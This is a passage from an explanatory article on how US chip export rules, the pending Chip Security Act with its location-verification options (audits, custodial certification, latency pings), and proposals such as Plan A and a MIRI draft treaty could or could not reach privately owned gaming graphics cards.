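Under Plan A, each country deliberately accepts that the other could halt its chips, which is meant to discourage both from breaking the deal. This power is easier to defend for a data center that trains frontier models than for one that also runs a hospital's software, and cloud companies often serve both kinds of customer. The signing keys would also be an obvious target for attackers, since anyone who stole them could stop a great many chips at once. None of this would affect a gaming computer unless the redesign of consumer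 chips included a similar mechanism, which Alexander doesn't suggest.

### Export rules in force

Existing American chip controls apply almost entirely to trade with other countries. Since the October 2023 rule, exporters have generally needed a license to send chips with a rating of 4,800 or more to China. The procedure is easier for gaming cards than for data center chips, because the exporter can notify the Commerce Department and ship the cards if officials don't object. The rule doesn't apply to someone who buys a card in the United States and keeps it there. It does apply to individuals who export, such as someone in Ohio who mails an RTX 5090 to a buyer in Shanghai.

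In January 2026 the department relaxed part of this policy and added conditions. It had previously refused most applications to send advanced chips to China. According to *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips*, it now considers each application on its merits if the chips come directly from the United States, have a rating below 21,000 and use memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Both the H100 and the RTX 5090 are well within these limits.

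Chipmakers licensed to sell abroad have to check who their customers are and make sure those customers check theirs. They also have to certify the customers' physical security and have an independent laboratory confirm that the chips are no faster than reported. Alexander lists these conditions to show how little attention such rules get, and points out that critics of Plan A said little about them. A likely reason is that the conditions bind exporters and, through them, foreign buyers, but don't affect Americans who already own a chip.

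### Location checks under the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act comes closer to reaching privately owned hardware because it would require location checks on chips after their sale. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025 to stop chips from being smuggled to China. Two months later, the administration's AI plan also recommended exploring location checks, according to Reuters' *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025).

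*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for any covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show whether the chip had gone somewhere it shouldn't. A chip that stayed in the United States would not need one.

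The mechanism need not be a tracking device. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) gave several options. Auditors could periodically visit the approved site and count the chips, or an American company that kept control of the chips could certify that none were missing. A third option was a "ping" between the chip and a trusted server at a known location, with the server timing the chip's reply. Signals travel through fiber-optic cable at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from less than about 1,000 kilometers away. This check can often show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but it isn't precise enough to identify a particular house.

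Supporters and opponents disagree about the bill's risks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, points out that audits would work for air-gapped data centers and that companies, not the government, would do the verifying. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that building location checks into chips would give attackers a new way in. That risk comes mainly from the ping, and choosing audits could avoid it, though Rehman worries that audits on a predictable schedule would give smugglers time to move the evidence.

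The chip industry's main trade group called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that supporters also say the bill has always been about data center chips, not gaming cards. The wording of the 2025 bill doesn't quite support them, because it identified covered chips by their export classification, which includes gaming cards with a rating of 4,800 or more. An RTX 5090 sold in Germany could therefore have needed a location check. Nvidia might also find it easier to put the same feature in every card than to make a separate American version, so owners in the United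 States could end up with it even though no law required it. The bill would also have had officials study further measures, including ways to throttle a chip's performance, and let them require such measures later. Many owners would be more bothered by a throttle that someone else controls than by a location check.

| Rule or plan | Who is bound | Could it reach a gaming card? |
|---|---|---|
| Export licensing since October 2023 (in force) | Exporters | Yes, if someone sends a fast one to a restricted country |
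| January 2026 chip rule (in force) | Exporters, and foreign buyers through license conditions | Only in exports to China |
| Chip Security Act (awaiting final votes) | Exporters and foreign holders of covered chips | Possibly, if it leaves the United States |
| Plan A (proposal) | Chip factories, buyers of AI chips and data centers | Through a cap or redesign, if production is set to double |
| MIRI draft treaty (proposal) | Countries, and through them the owners of covered clusters | Yes, in groups of about 38 or more, and perhaps singly under a broad definition of AI chips |

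The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. In July 2026, the Senate's annual defense bill was due to include it and two other measures on chip exports, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Negotiators released the final text of the defense bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on December 8. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported the next day that the text includes all three measures and that both chambers still had to hold their final votes. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the controls have support from both parties and are expected to pass Congress within days. If they pass, the Commerce Department will choose among the permitted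 kinds of location check, and that choice will determine whether chipmakers have to build anything into the hardware.
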